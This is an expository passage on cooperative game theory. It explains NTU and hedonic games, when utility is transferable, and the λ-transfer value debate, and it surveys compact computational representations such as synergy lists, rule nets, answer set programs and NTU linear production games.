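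Both notions give sets that are closed, convex and comprehensive. In a game with finitely many moves, α-effectiveness always gives a set with flat faces, while β-effectiveness can give one with a curved boundary. For example, if we change both 1s in the table to 0s, the boundary under β-effectiveness is the curve √a + √b = 1, where a and b are the losses of players 1 and 2.

### Outcomes without numbers and hedonic games

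Sometimes we know which outcomes players prefer, but not by how much. The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* define an NTU game for this case by a set of players, a set X of outcomes, each player's ranking of the outcomes, and a function V that maps each coalition to the outcomes it can bring about. A coalition blocks an outcome if it can bring about another one that all its members prefer. In the voting example, X contains the two projects, and any two players can bring about either one.

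We can turn such a game into one with payoff vectors by giving each player higher numbers for better outcomes and equal numbers for equally good ones. Any numbers that match the players' rankings lead to the same blocking coalitions, because blocking depends only on whether each member prefers one outcome to another.

In a hedonic game, players care only about who is in their coalition. Each player ranks all the coalitions that include them, and an outcome is a partition of all the players into separate coalitions. A coalition blocks a partition if every member would rather be in that coalition than in their current one. People choosing flatmates play a hedonic game if they care only about who they live with. Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, treats hedonic games as a subclass of NTU games.

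The cycle from the first section, in which x prefers to be with y, y with z and z with x, also gives a hedonic game. In the lecture notes' version, each player also ranks the group of three below either pair but above being alone. The core is again empty, because any pair blocks the group of three and the pairs block one another as before.

Yet the group of three is stable against moves by individuals, because a player who leaves it ends up alone, which is the worst outcome for that player. The lecture notes call a partition Nash stable if no player wants to move individually to another of its coalitions or to be alone. In this game, the group of three is the only Nash stable partition. If the players preferred being alone to being in a group of three, no partition would be Nash stable.

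The lecture notes translate a hedonic game into the general form by giving each coalition one outcome, which stands for the coalition forming. But the grand coalition can then bring about only the outcome in which everyone is together, so the core leaves out all other partitions. Suppose players 1 and 2 like each other best and would rather be alone than with player 3. The partition into {1,2} and {3} is stable, but the translated game has an empty core, because players 1 and 2 block the only outcome open to the grand coalition. To keep the stable partition, V(N) must contain one outcome for every partition of the players.

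### Three feasible sets

Suppose two people can divide €100 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. Each person's utility is the square root of the euros they receive, so each extra euro adds less utility than the last. If one person takes everything, the payoffs are (10,0) or (0,10), and an equal division gives each about 7.07. V(N) consists of a quarter circle from (10,0) to (0,10), which bulges outwards, and everything below it. The payoffs on this arc add up to anything from 10 to about 14.1, so no single worth can describe the pair. Each person alone can get at most 0, so the core is the entire arc.

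This set is convex even without lotteries. Tossing a coin for the whole €100 gives each person an average utility of 5, which is worse than an equal division. If the two liked risk and their utility grew with the square of the money, the boundary would curve inwards. A coin toss would then be better for both than an equal division, and V(N) would be convex only if they could use lotteries.

In an exchange economy without money, what a coalition can do depends on what its members own. Kaneko and Wooders include a payoff vector in V(S) if the members of S can redistribute their own goods among themselves so that each gets at least the stated utility. Suppose Ann and Carla each have four loaves of bread, and Bob has four pieces of cheese. Each person's utility is the square root of the product of their amounts of bread and cheese, so bread without cheese is worth nothing.

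Ann and Carla can therefore get at most 0 each as a pair. Ann and Bob do best if each takes the same share of the bread as of the cheese. If Ann takes a quarter of both, she gets 1 and Bob gets 3. The upper boundary of their feasible set is the line segment from (4,0) to (0,4). The boundary for a TU coalition worth 4 includes the same segment but continues past both ends. Ann and Bob cannot have (5,−1), because once Ann has all the bread and cheese, Bob has nothing more to give.

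We could also measure utility by the product itself instead of its square root. Each person's ranking of bundles of bread and cheese would stay the same, so the same coalitions would block the same allocations. But the boundary would curve inwards from (16,0) through (4,4) to (0,16), so V(S) would no longer be convex. Convexity therefore means little in an economy where utility numbers only represent rankings.

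A public good is available to everyone at once, so a coalition cannot divide it. *Cooperation and the Design of Public Goods* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2025) gives the example of three bus riders who each pay $1 towards two lines. Rider 1 lives and works in the suburbs and can use only the long line A. Riders 2 and 3 live and work downtown and can use either A or the short line B. To add numbers to this example, suppose that $1 pays for one bus an hour on A or three on B, and that a rider's utility is the number of buses an hour they can use.

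If the three riders spend all their money on A, their payoffs are (3,3,3), and if they spend it all on B, their payoffs are (0,9,9). Each dollar moved from A to B lowers rider 1's payoff by 1 and raises those of riders 2 and 3 by 2 each. V(N) therefore consists of the line segment between these two vectors and all the vectors below it. Riders 2 and 3 on their own would spend their $2 on B and get (6,6). Their feasible set has a square corner at that point, because they use the same buses and neither can give up service to improve the other's.

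Riders 2 and 3 block any plan that spends more than $1.50 on A, which would give each of them less than 6. Rider 1 alone could run one bus an hour on A, and so blocks any plan that spends less than $1 on it. The plans in between are in the core, with payoffs from (1,7,7) to (1.5,6,6). Martínez Mori and Toriello mention real disputes over local funding in which St. George, Louisiana, separated from Baton Rouge and the suburb of Buckhead came close to leaving Atlanta.

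## In what sense the NTU model is more general

Any TU game is also an NTU game, in which V(S) contains all vectors whose entries add up to at most v(S). Greco and colleagues call this the standard encoding. It loses no information, because v(S) can be recovered as the largest total of any vector in V(S). For a pair worth 3, V(S) is the line through (3,0) and (0,3) and everything below it. A set like this, made up of a flat boundary and everything on one side of it, is called a half-space, and it meets all the regularity conditions of the previous section.

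The encoding also leaves the core unchanged, because the earlier argument about blocking in TU games also applies to the sets V(S). If v(S) > x(S), adding an equal share of the surplus v(S) − x(S) to each member's payoff in x gives a vector in V(S), so S blocks x. Conversely, if S blocks x with a vector y from V(S), then x(S) < y(S) ≤ v(S). A feasible vector x is therefore in the core of either game exactly when x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

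Only the first half of this argument relies on transferring utility between players. The second half holds in any NTU game if v(S) is the largest total payoff in V(S). A feasible vector that satisfies all the inequalities is therefore in the core whether or not players can make transfers. But without transfers, a vector can also be in the core while violating some of the inequalities.

### Half-spaces and units of utility

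By the literal definition, an NTU game is a TU game only if every V(S) is a half-space on whose boundary one member gives up one unit of utility for each unit another gains. But the units of utility are arbitrary. If we measure player 1's payoff in cents and player 2's in euros, a pair that can divide €3 has the feasible set x₁ + 100x₂ ≤ 300. The rate of exchange is then 100 to 1, although the pair is still dividing the same €3.

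So we should be free to multiply each player's utility by a positive constant λᵢ. The game is TU in the new units exactly when each V(S) is the set of vectors x for which the sum of λᵢxᵢ over the members of S is at most some number c(S), with the same constants for every coalition. Geometrically, each V(S) is a half-space, and its normal (the vector perpendicular to its boundary) has the same entry λᵢ for player i in every coalition that includes i.

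A single pair that exchanges utility at a constant rate always meets this condition, but with three players the pairs' rates must be consistent with each other. Suppose the feasible sets of the pairs are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3 and x₁ + 2x₃ ≤ 3. The first requires λ₁ = λ₂, the second λ₂ = λ₃, and the third λ₃ = 2λ₁. No positive constants satisfy all three equations, so no choice of units makes this a TU game, even though each pair can transfer utility in either direction without limit.

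If utility numbers only represent rankings, we may also stretch them unevenly. *Transferable utility and demand functions* (Chiappori and Gugl, 2020) defines utility as transferable if some choice of utility scales makes the boundary a straight line with slope −1 at all prices and incomes. In the previous section, two people divided €100 and each had utility equal to the square root of their share, so their boundary was a quarter circle. Squaring both utilities turns it into the line segment from (100,0) to (0,100). The core stays the same because each person still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the new numbers no longer describe how the two would choose between lotteries.

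This segment ends where one person runs out of money, whereas the boundary of a half-space goes on forever. The missing part does not affect the core if players can afford every payment that leaves them at least as well off as they would be alone. Any player who gets less than they could get alone blocks the payoff vector, and a coalition that blocks any other vector gives its members more than that vector does, so it needs only payments they can afford. Kaneko and Wooders warn that this condition can fail in large games, where some solutions may require payments beyond the players' budgets.

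### What transferable utility requires of preferences

Players who can pay each other cash can transfer money, but this transfers utility at a constant rate only if their preferences have a special form. In the standard version, a player's utility from an outcome x together with a gain of m euros is u(x) + m, where m is negative for a loss. Kaneko and Wooders present a result from Kaneko's work of 1976, which says that a player's preferences have this form exactly when they meet four conditions:

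- The player can rank all combinations of outcomes and money consistently.
- The player prefers more money to less.
- Some amount of money makes up for any change of outcome.
- If the player is indifferent between two combinations, adding the same amount of money to both leaves the player indifferent.

The proof constructs u from the player's willingness to pay. We choose one outcome as a benchmark and let u(x) be the amount of money that, added to the benchmark, makes it as good as x for the player. The fourth condition ensures that this amount does not depend on how much money the player already has. The outcome x with m euros is therefore as good as the benchmark with u(x) + m euros, so the player ranks pairs of outcome and money by u(x) + m.

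The fourth condition is the most demanding. It implies, for example, that someone would pay the same amount for a sea view whether rich or poor. Economists say that such a person has no income effects.

Income effects can make a game NTU even if the players may pay each other any amount they have. Suppose Ann and Bob have €1,000 between them and share a flat with one large room. Each person's utility is the number of euros they hold, multiplied by 1.5 if they have the large room. If Ann has the room and all the money, the payoffs are (1500,0). If she keeps the room and gives Bob €600, the payoffs are (600,600). The total falls from 1,500 to 1,200, so the pair has no single worth. The boundary of the feasible payoffs bends inwards at (600,600), and no change of utility scales would straighten it for every amount of money they might have.

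If the players can use lotteries, they must also be indifferent to risk, so that an even chance of €0 or €10 is as good to them as €5. Kaneko and Wooders argue that this assumption is reasonable for small, repeated gambles, because people who can save and borrow can even out their gains and losses.

Aumann (1960) proved in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities* that, with at least three players, utility is unrestrictedly transferable if and only if each player's utility is linear in money. This equivalence does not hold for two players. For example, suppose that gaining m euros changes a person's utility by m³ and losing m euros changes it by −m³. If one person pays another €2, the first loses 8 units of utility and the second gains 8, so the total stays the same. But if one person pays €1 each to two others, that person loses 8 while the others gain only 1 each, so the total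 falls by 6.

An exchange economy can have transferable utility without any money. *When do market games have transferable utility?* (Bergstrom and Varian, 1985) shows that the economy generates a TU game if each consumer i's indirect utility, the highest utility the consumer can reach with income mᵢ at prices p, can be written in the Gorman polar form α(p)mᵢ + βᵢ(p). At any given prices, an extra unit of income then adds the same amount of utility for everyone, rich or poor. Conversely, the paper shows that if utility is transferable near an efficient allocation, then indirect utility can be written in this form near the prices that support the allocation.

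The bread and cheese economy of the previous section meets this condition. Each person's utility was the square root of the product of their amounts of bread and cheese. People with these preferences spend half their income on each good, so their indirect utility is their income divided by twice the square root of the product of the two prices. This divisor is the same for everyone, which is why Ann and Bob's boundary was straight.

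Now suppose Bob cares more about cheese, so that his utility is the amount of bread to the power ¼ times the amount of cheese to the power ¾. If he and Ann start with two loaves and two pieces of cheese each, he can trade her half a loaf for 0.4 pieces of cheese. Her utility stays at 2 and his rises from 2 to about 2.13. The boundary now bulges outwards. Each person's indirect utility is still proportional to income, but the factor is no longer the same for both.

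Chiappori and Gugl extend the condition to households that buy some goods to share. Each member's utility must be linear in their private spending, and the factor must again be the same for everyone, although it may depend on the shared goods. If Ann and Bob moved to a nicer flat that multiplied both their utilities by 1.5, utility would still be transferable. The large room is different because it multiplies only one person's utility. Chiappori and Gugl think the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much the members of a group can differ.

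Economists can test the assumption of transferable utility with data. *Testable implications of transferable utility* (Chiappori, 2010) shows that a household with transferable utility must behave like a single decision maker with a particular kind of utility function. *Is utility transferable?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2015) develops a test that needs only prices and the household's total purchases. The test is the same for any household size, because any purchases consistent with transferable utility among several people are also consistent with one person's choices.

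### How transfers create and destroy stability

Allowing transfers affects the core because it lets coalitions reach more payoff vectors. Smaller coalitions can then block more proposals, and the grand coalition has more proposals to choose from.

In the three-player game from the first section, each pair could secure 2 for one member and 1 for the other. Suppose all three together can now also reach (1.2, 1.2, 1.2). Without transfers, this vector is in the core, because in every pair the member who would get 1 prefers 1.2.

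With transfers, each pair has 3 to divide and can give both members 1.5, so every pair blocks the equal division, which gives each player only 1.2. Any division in the core must satisfy x + y ≥ 3, y + z ≥ 3 and x + z ≥ 3, where each player's name stands for their payoff. Adding these inequalities counts each payoff twice, so the three payoffs must total at least 4.5. The grand coalition has only 3.6, so the core is empty.

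Suppose instead that we add only the vector (4, 0.5, 0.5) for the grand coalition. Without transfers, y and z block it because they can get 2 and 1 as a pair. The pairs block all the other outcomes as before, so the core is empty. With transfers, the grand coalition can divide 5, more than the 4.5 required. Player x can give 7/6 to each of the others, which leaves each player with 5/3 and each pair with about 3.33. Player x can keep at most 2 of the original 4, since y and z need at least 3 between them.

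Conitzer and Sandholm also consider games in which only the grand coalition can make transfers, as might happen if payments need an institution that all the players have joined. Such a game has a non-empty core whenever the game with no transfers or the game with full transfers has one. Smaller coalitions can block no more than they could without transfers, and if a core vector adds up to less than the grand coalition's largest total, the players can share the difference equally.

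In majority voting, letting players buy each other's votes can destroy stability, as in the voting example of the previous section, but it cannot create it. This follows from a 1975 result of Kaneko's, which Kaneko and Wooders describe. When players can buy votes, the core is non-empty only if one option gives every majority its highest total payoff, and the core then contains only that option's payoffs, with no payments between players. This outcome would also be stable if buying votes were forbidden.

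### Excess without a single worth

The core carries over easily to NTU games because it depends only on whether each player prefers one payoff to another. Other solutions for TU games use the worths in calculations. The nucleolus, for example, uses the excess v(S) − x(S), which measures how dissatisfied coalition S is with the vector x. The nucleolus minimizes the largest excess, then the second largest, and so on. Kaneko and Wooders point out that comparing the dissatisfaction of different coalitions already goes beyond the basic TU model.

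An NTU game has no v(S) to put into this formula. Greco and colleagues describe four conditions that Kalai proposed in 1975 for a replacement formula. A coalition's excess should depend only on its own members' payoffs, fall when they all gain, be zero on the boundary of V(S), and vary continuously. One function that meets these conditions is the total increase in the members' payoffs when all are raised by equal amounts until they reach the boundary.

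More than one excess function satisfies the four conditions. Under the proposal (4, 0.5, 0.5), y and z get 0.5 each, but as a pair they can get 2 and 1 respectively. If we raise both payoffs equally, we must stop when z reaches 1, after a total increase of 1. If we raise y's payoff three times as fast as z's, they reach 2 and 1 together, after a total increase of 2. In any TU game, both methods give v(S) − x(S), because only the total matters. In an NTU game, the choice of method can change which coalition has the largest excess, and therefore the nucleolus.

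### The λ-transfer value and its critics

The Shapley value also requires a number for each coalition, because it averages each player's contributions to the coalitions' worths. In 1969 Shapley proposed getting these numbers by imagining that players could transfer utility. Each player i is given a positive weight λᵢ. Let w(S) be the largest total that coalition S can achieve when each member's payoff is multiplied by that member's weight. This defines a TU game w. A payoff vector x is a λ-transfer value if it is feasible for the grand coalition in the original game and λᵢxᵢ equals player i's Shapley value in w, for every i. Because x is feasible in the original game, the players can achieve it without making the imagined transfers.

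In the example of two people dividing €100, the boundary of their possible payoffs is a quarter circle of radius 10. With equal weights of 1, their largest total payoff is about 14.14. The Shapley value gives each person half, or 7.07, which they can achieve by dividing the money equally. With weights of 2 and 1, their largest weighted total is about 22.36, and each person's half is 11.18. Dividing by the weights gives payoffs of 5.59 and 11.18, but neither person can get more than 10, so these weights do not produce a λ-transfer value.

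Shapley proved that such values exist, but a game may have several. Aumann (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, characterised them by axioms that combine those for the Shapley value with those for Nash's solution to the two-person bargaining problem.

Roth objected in 1980 with a three-player example. In a version with illustrative numbers, players 1 and 2 can get 50 each by forming a pair. Either of them can instead pair with player 3, who then gets 60 while the partner gets 40. A player alone gets 0, and all three together can only choose one of the pairs, by lottery if they like. With equal weights, every pair and the grand coalition have a total of 100, so the Shapley value gives each player 33⅓. The players can achieve this on average with a lottery that picks players 1 and 2 with probability 4/9 and each of the other pairs with probability 5/18, so the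 equal split is a λ-transfer value.

Roth thought this was the wrong answer. Players 1 and 2 both like their own pair best and need nobody else's consent to form it. They look interchangeable with player 3 in the TU game only because player 3 can compensate a partner there, which the actual rules do not allow.

In *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, Aumann (1985) replied that players 1 and 2 are not certain to form a pair. If player 1 refuses a partnership with player 3, player 3 may reach an agreement with player 2 and leave player 1 with nothing. Player 1 may therefore be wiser to accept 40 than to hold out for 50. This argument is reasonable for these numbers, but the λ-transfer value stays at 33⅓ each even if player 3 gets 99 and player 3's partner gets only 1. Players 1 and 2 then give up almost nothing by refusing player 3. Roth (1986) answered Aumann in a paper also titled *On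 the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Aumann's rejoinder (1986) appeared in the same issue of Econometrica.

Shafer's objection, also from 1980, concerned exchange economies. In a version of his example, Ann has 12 loaves of bread, Bob has 12 pieces of cheese, and Carla has nothing. Ann and Bob only want sandwiches, so each one's utility is the smaller of their amounts of bread and cheese. Carla likes either food on its own, and her utility is half the sum of her amounts. With equal weights, the total utility is 12 for Ann and Bob together, 6 for Carla with either of them, and 12 for all three. The Shapley value gives 5 each to Ann and Bob and 2 to Carla. She gets two loaves and two pieces of cheese, although she has nothing to offer anyone.

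Aumann's argument about refusing an offer is harder to apply here. If Ann gives her bread to Carla, Carla's utility rises to 6 but Ann's stays at 0, so Ann gains nothing by dealing with Carla instead of Bob.

Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, raised the related problem that identical people can get different payoffs. If weights of zero are allowed, we can add a twin of Carla with weight 0, who gets nothing while Carla still gets 2. Scafuri and Yannelis showed that the payoffs can differ even when all the weights are positive.

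Hart argues in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* that these difficulties disappear under an older solution by Harsanyi. Harsanyi's solution assigns every coalition payoffs that it can reach without transfers. With equal weights, any two members of a coalition must also gain equally from each other's presence. In Roth's example, players 1 and 3 then get 40 each as a pair, since player 1 cannot get more. For all three players, the solution gives 36⅔ each to players 1 and 2 and 26⅔ to player 3. If player 3's partner gets only 1, the solution gives 49⅔, 49⅔ and ⅔, which is close to Roth's answer. In the sandwich example, it gives 6 each to Ann and Bob and nothing to Carla.

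Axioms alone do not settle which solution is better. In *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, Hart (1985) characterised Harsanyi's solution by axioms that look identical to Aumann's, but applied them to lists of payoffs for all coalitions, while Aumann applied them to payoffs for the grand coalition alone. Agreement with the TU case does not settle the choice either, because these solutions all give the ordinary Shapley value in every TU game.

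Another approach is to model the bargaining itself. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Bargaining and Value*, study a procedure that leads to the Shapley value in TU games and to a third solution, the consistent value of Maschler and Owen, in NTU games. They show that, within a certain class of variations on the procedure, every variation that gives the Shapley value in TU games also gives the consistent value in NTU games. This supports the consistent value for people who bargain in roughly this way, but other procedures could lead to other solutions.

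### Effects on outsiders and Resource Task Games

The NTU model is more general than the TU model, but both assume that what a coalition can do does not depend on how the other players organise themselves. Suppose a country's fishing is worth 5 if its two neighbours agree to keep a shared lake clean, and 2 if they do not. In a TU game, the country on its own can have only one worth. In an NTU game, its feasible set could contain both 2 and 5, but this would mean that the country can secure 5 whatever its neighbours do. Games in partition function form can represent this case because they let a coalition's worth depend on how the other players are grouped.

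In some models, outsiders' actions can affect a coalition's payoffs, and the coalition handles this by assuming the worst case. *Resource Task Games* (2025), by Newman, Gerding and colleagues, describes players who put resources into tasks. Each player's utility depends on the progress of all the tasks, minus the cost of the player's own contribution. A coalition evaluates a plan by the lowest utility each member could get, whatever outsiders do with their resources. Collecting these guaranteed payoffs into a set V(S) for each coalition S gives an NTU game.

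Newman and colleagues show that these games can reproduce any TU game in which every coalition has a positive worth, even though they do not assume that players can transfer utility. Each coalition has one task, and each player has one indivisible unit of a resource. A coalition forms if all its members put their units into its task. Players also have a divisible resource that they use to claim a share of the worth. If x and y form a pair worth 3, and x puts 2 units into its claim and y puts in 1, they get utilities of 2 and 1 from the division. If they put in 1 unit each, each gets 1.5. Each member of a coalition that forms also gets a bonus of 1.

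In this construction, the utility functions divide the worth according to the claims, so the players never pay each other. Newman and colleagues prove that an outcome is in the core of the TU game exactly when the corresponding outcome is stable in the Resource Task Game. They allow the players to split into several coalitions, so the result also covers games in which forming the grand coalition would be wasteful. But the construction needs one task for each coalition, which is more than a billion tasks for a game with 30 players, so the translation is no shorter than a full table of worths. Newman and colleagues suggest that a similar construction may work for NTU games, but leave this for future research.

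## Writing an NTU game down for a computer

We can always write down a TU game as a table of 2ⁿ − 1 worths, rounded to the nearest cent if necessary. In an NTU game, most of the feasible sets are infinite, and rounding helps less. Suppose two players' payoffs lie between €0 and €100. To record the boundary of their feasible set to the nearest cent, we could list the most that the second player can get for each payoff of the first, which takes 10,001 numbers. With three players, we would need the third player's highest payoff for every combination of the other two's payoffs, or about 100 million numbers. Each further player multiplies this number by about 10,000.

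A practical notation for NTU games therefore needs a short way to describe a single set V(S), which is possible only for sets of certain shapes. It also needs a way to derive the sets of all 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions from much less data.

### Lists of vectors

The simplest notation lists a finite number of best vectors for each coalition. A vector x is in V(S) if and only if some vector on the list for S gives every member of S at least as much as x does. The three-player game from the first section needs nine vectors: 0 for each single player, (2,1) for xy, (2,1) for yz, (1,2) for xz, and (2,1,0), (0,2,1) and (1,0,2) for all three. The outcome (0,0,0) needs no entry because each of the last three vectors gives every player at least as much. Martínez Mori and Toriello recount that Kintali and colleagues used such explicit lists in 2013 to study how hard it is to find core vectors.

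A finite list of vectors gives V(S) a stepped boundary, so it cannot describe the sloping boundary of a TU game exactly. Listing every way to divide €3 in whole cents takes 301 vectors for two players and about 63 quadrillion for ten. The list must also have at least one vector for each coalition, however simple the game is.

Conitzer and Sandholm shorten the list by leaving out coalitions that create no synergy, as they do for TU games. Each entry pairs a coalition with one vector it can secure, and a coalition may have several entries. V(S) contains every vector we can get by splitting S into disjoint coalitions that have entries, choosing one entry for each, and joining their vectors. Each player alone has an entry with payoff 0, so at least one such split always exists.

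Suppose the players are a, b, c and d. Besides the four entries for single players, the list contains (3,1) and (1,3) for ab, (4,1) for bc and (2,2) for cd. These eight entries produce seven vectors for the grand coalition.

| Split | Payoffs to a, b, c, d |
|---|---|
| ab and cd | (3,1,2,2) and (1,3,2,2) |
| ab, c and d | (3,1,0,0) and (1,3,0,0) |
| bc, a and d | (0,4,1,0) |
| cd, a and b | (0,0,2,2) |
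| a, b, c and d | (0,0,0,0) |

In a TU game, only the split with the highest total would matter. Here we also need the split into bc, a and d, although its total is 5 and the highest is 8, because no other split gives b a payoff of 4.

Under Conitzer and Sandholm's definition, V(S) contains only the joined vectors, so this V(N) contains (3,1,0,0) but not (3,1,1,1). If players can throw utility away, we can also add every vector below a joined one. As in the three-player game, adding them cannot make an empty core non-empty.

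Like the synergy lists for TU games, synergy vectors can describe only superadditive games. They can describe every superadditive game in which each coalition has finitely many vectors, if we measure each player's utility so that being alone is worth 0. In the worst case, every coalition creates synergy and the list is as long as the full one.

### A TU game with constraints

Greco and colleagues start from a TU game and add constraints on how coalitions may divide their worths. The constraints are linear equations and inequalities in the players' payoffs x₁, …, xₙ and possibly some auxiliary variables. Some of the variables may have to be whole numbers, so the system is mixed-integer.

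A vector is in V(S) if its entries add up to at most v(S) and it can be extended to a solution of the whole system by choosing payoffs for the players outside S and values for the auxiliary variables. Geometrically, the vectors that meet the second condition form the projection of the set of solutions onto the coordinates of the members of S.

In their earlier example, where three players earn 3 together and smaller coalitions earn 0, the constraints require that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and that all three payoffs be whole numbers. V(N) contains (1,1,1) but not (1,0,2). Players 1 and 3 can have (0,0) as a pair, because giving player 2 a payoff of 2 extends this vector to a solution. The extension only confirms that (0,0) is compatible with the constraints, so nobody has to be able to pay player 2 this amount.

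Auxiliary variables can represent decisions. Suppose a customer pays €100 for two tasks and coordination costs €10, which leaves agents 1 and 2 with €90 to divide. Agent 1 can do the first task at a cost of €30 and the second at a cost of €40. Agent 2 can do only the second, at a cost of €20. Greco and colleagues model such cases with a variable for each pair of agent and task, which is 1 if the agent does the task and 0 otherwise. The constraints require exactly one agent to do each task and each agent's payment to cover that agent's costs.

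If agent 1 does both tasks, it must get at least 70 and agent 2 at least 0. If they share the work, agent 1 must get at least 30 and agent 2 at least 20. V(N) therefore consists of two triangles that touch at (70,20). It contains (70,0) and (30,20) but not their midpoint (50,10), which would not cover both agents' costs under either arrangement.

A variable that must be 0 or 1 can also express a choice between two constraints. Let y be such a variable and U a very large number. Then the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 + Uy and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 5 + U(1 − y) require that players 1 and 2 get at most 3 in total or that players 2 and 3 get at most 5 in total. If y is 0, the limit of 3 applies and the other limit is too high to matter. If y is 1, only the limit of 5 matters.

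With whole-number variables, a short system of inequalities can describe a huge number of vectors. Greco and colleagues prove this for imputations, which are the vectors in V(N) that give each player at least what they could get alone and that no other vector in V(N) improves on for everyone. In their game, n + 1 players can earn n together, and smaller coalitions earn 0. Each of the first n players must get 0 or 1, and the last player must get at least n minus what the others get. This takes 2n + 1 inequalities, two for each of the first n players and one for the last.

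Since the total cannot exceed n, the last player gets what the others leave. With n = 3 there are eight imputations, from (0,0,0,3) to (1,1,1,0). For any n there are 2ⁿ, one for each way of choosing which of the other players get 1. With n = 30, the system has 61 inequalities and the game has 1,073,741,824 imputations. A list of best vectors would have to include all of them, because they have the same total and so none lies below another.

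Without constraints, the notation describes an ordinary TU game, so it covers all TU games. Greco and colleagues also show that constraints can restrict a TU game's imputations to any finite subset. But the same constraints apply to every coalition, so the notation cannot represent some simple NTU games, including the three-player game. In that game, x and y can get (2,1) as a pair, so v(xy) would have to be at least 3. All three players together can get (0,2,1), so this vector would have to satisfy the constraints. Then x and y could also get (0,2) as a pair, because these payoffs add up to less than 3 and extend to (0,2,1). In the original game, though, y cannot get 2 by working with x.

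Greco and colleagues suggest that further research could explore giving each coalition its own constraints. This would remove the limitation, but it would again require a compact way to describe exponentially many sets of constraints.

### Rules for coalitions and for individual players

*Infeasibility Certificates and the Complexity of the Core in Coalitional Games* (Scarcello, Malizia and Palopoli, 2007) proposes a compact representation of NTU games based on marginal contribution nets. The rules for an NTU game must determine what each member of a coalition can get, not only the coalition's total worth.

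In a simplified rule-based scheme, each rule lists one or more payoff vectors, and a coalition picks one vector from every rule that applies to it. The members' payoffs are the sums of the chosen vectors. Suppose one rule lists (2,1) and (1,2) for a and b when both are present, and another adds 1 to a's payoff when c is absent. Then the pair a and b can get (3,1) or (2,2), but all three players together can get only (2,1,0) or (1,2,0). Since a loses 1 when c joins, the game is not superadditive, and no list of synergy vectors can describe it.

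This scheme can describe any game in which each coalition has finitely many vectors, because we can write a separate rule for each coalition. The rule requires all the coalition's members to be present and everyone else to be absent, and it gives that coalition's vectors. As with the original nets, the description is short only if a few rules cover many coalitions.

Elkind and Wooldridge adapted the nets to hedonic games in *Hedonic Coalition Nets* (2009). Each player has their own set of rules, and their utility from a coalition is the total value of the rules in that set that the coalition fits. Suppose Ann is choosing flatmates and has three rules: 5 if Bob is present, 2 if Carla is present, and −10 if both are. She gets 5 with Bob, 2 with Carla, −3 with both and 0 alone.

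Hedonic coalition nets use rules to describe players' preferences over coalitions. They can describe every hedonic game, but some games need exponentially many rules. If players judge each possible partner separately, a game with 30 players needs only 30 × 29 = 870 rules, while a full ranking would cover 536,870,912 coalitions for each player.

In 2004 Ballester used another notation for hedonic games, in which each player ranks only the coalitions they like at least as much as being alone. A coalition that one of its members leaves out cannot be part of a stable outcome, because that member would rather be alone. The lists are short if the players are choosy. A player who likes everybody must list every coalition they could join, whereas in a hedonic coalition net one rule for each possible partner might be enough.

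If S forms as a single coalition, a hedonic coalition net gives it one vector, which we find by adding up the members' rules. But V(N) must include a vector for every partition of the players into coalitions. Ten players can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and 30 players in about 8.5 × 10²³ ways.

### Answer set programs

*Modeling and Reasoning about NTU Games via Answer Set Programming* (Amendola, Greco and colleagues, 2016) uses a programming language to describe NTU games. In answer set programming, the programmer writes if-then rules that describe what counts as a solution, without specifying how to find one. Software called a solver then looks for answer sets, which are collections of facts that satisfy all the rules and contain only facts that the rules justify.

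For example, we could describe the choice between two projects in the earlier voting game with two rules: project 1 is chosen if project 2 is not, and project 2 is chosen if project 1 is not. Choosing only project 1 is an answer set, because the first rule justifies it and the second does not apply. Choosing only project 2 is likewise an answer set. If neither is chosen, both rules are violated. Choosing both is not an answer set either, because then neither rule applies and nothing justifies the choices.

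We can complete the description by making both rules require a coalition of at least two members and adding rules that give the payoffs from each project. If we then enter the members of S as facts, each answer set corresponds to a vector in V(S). The solver finds (10,0) and (0,15) for players 1 and 3, and (10,10,0) and (0,0,15) for all three players.

Answer set programming is particularly convenient for problems that involve chains of steps, such as finding routes. Suppose each player owns some roads, and a coalition can use only its members' roads. Two rules are enough to define which places the coalition can reach from its depot: the depot is reachable, and a place is reachable if one of the coalition's roads leads there from a reachable place. Because every fact needs a justification, two villages with roads only to each other do not count as reachable.

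In *Answers set programs for non-transferable utility games*, Amendola, Greco and Veltri (2022) report that answer set programs can describe every NTU game over a finite set of alternatives, including games that arise in scheduling, routing and planning. They also present a prototype that uses an existing solver.

### NTU linear production games

An NTU linear production game describes players who pool their resources to make public goods but value those goods differently. Martínez Mori and Toriello define such a game by three kinds of data:

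- a production matrix A, which gives the amount of each resource needed to make one unit of each good
- a vector bⁱ for each player i, which gives the amount of each resource that the player owns
- a vector vⁱ for each player i, which gives the player's utility from one unit of each good

A coalition S chooses a plan x, which lists a non-negative amount of each good. The plan is feasible if Ax ≤ b(S), where b(S) is the sum of the members' resources. Player i's utility is vⁱ · x, the sum of the amounts weighted by the player's valuations. Since the goods are public, every member benefits from the full amount. V(S) contains every vector u for which some feasible plan gives each member i a utility of at least uᵢ. In the TU version of the model, which Owen introduced in 1975, a coalition instead sells the goods it makes and divides the revenue.

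Eleven numbers fully describe the bus example from the section on NTU games. Money is the only resource, and each of the three riders has $1. One bus an hour costs $1 on line A and a third of a dollar on line B. Rider 1 values line A at 1 and line B at 0, while riders 2 and 3 value both lines at 1.

To test whether (1,7,7) is in V(N), we look for a plan that costs at most $3 and runs at least one bus an hour on A and at least seven in total. One bus on A and six on B cost exactly $3, so the vector is feasible. The cheapest plan for (2,7,7) runs two buses on A and five on B and costs about $3.67, so that vector is not feasible. In general, finding a suitable plan is a linear programming problem, solvable in polynomial time.

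The description remains manageable for large games. In a study of Chicago buses, Martínez Mori and Toriello used a game with 1,430 riders and 499 lines. The game has 713,570 valuations, while the number of coalitions has 431 digits.

A coalition can mix any two feasible plans, so V(S) is always convex and its boundary consists of flat pieces. The notation therefore cannot represent indivisible goods or the three-player game, whose V(N) is not convex.

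### Why explicit inequalities can fail

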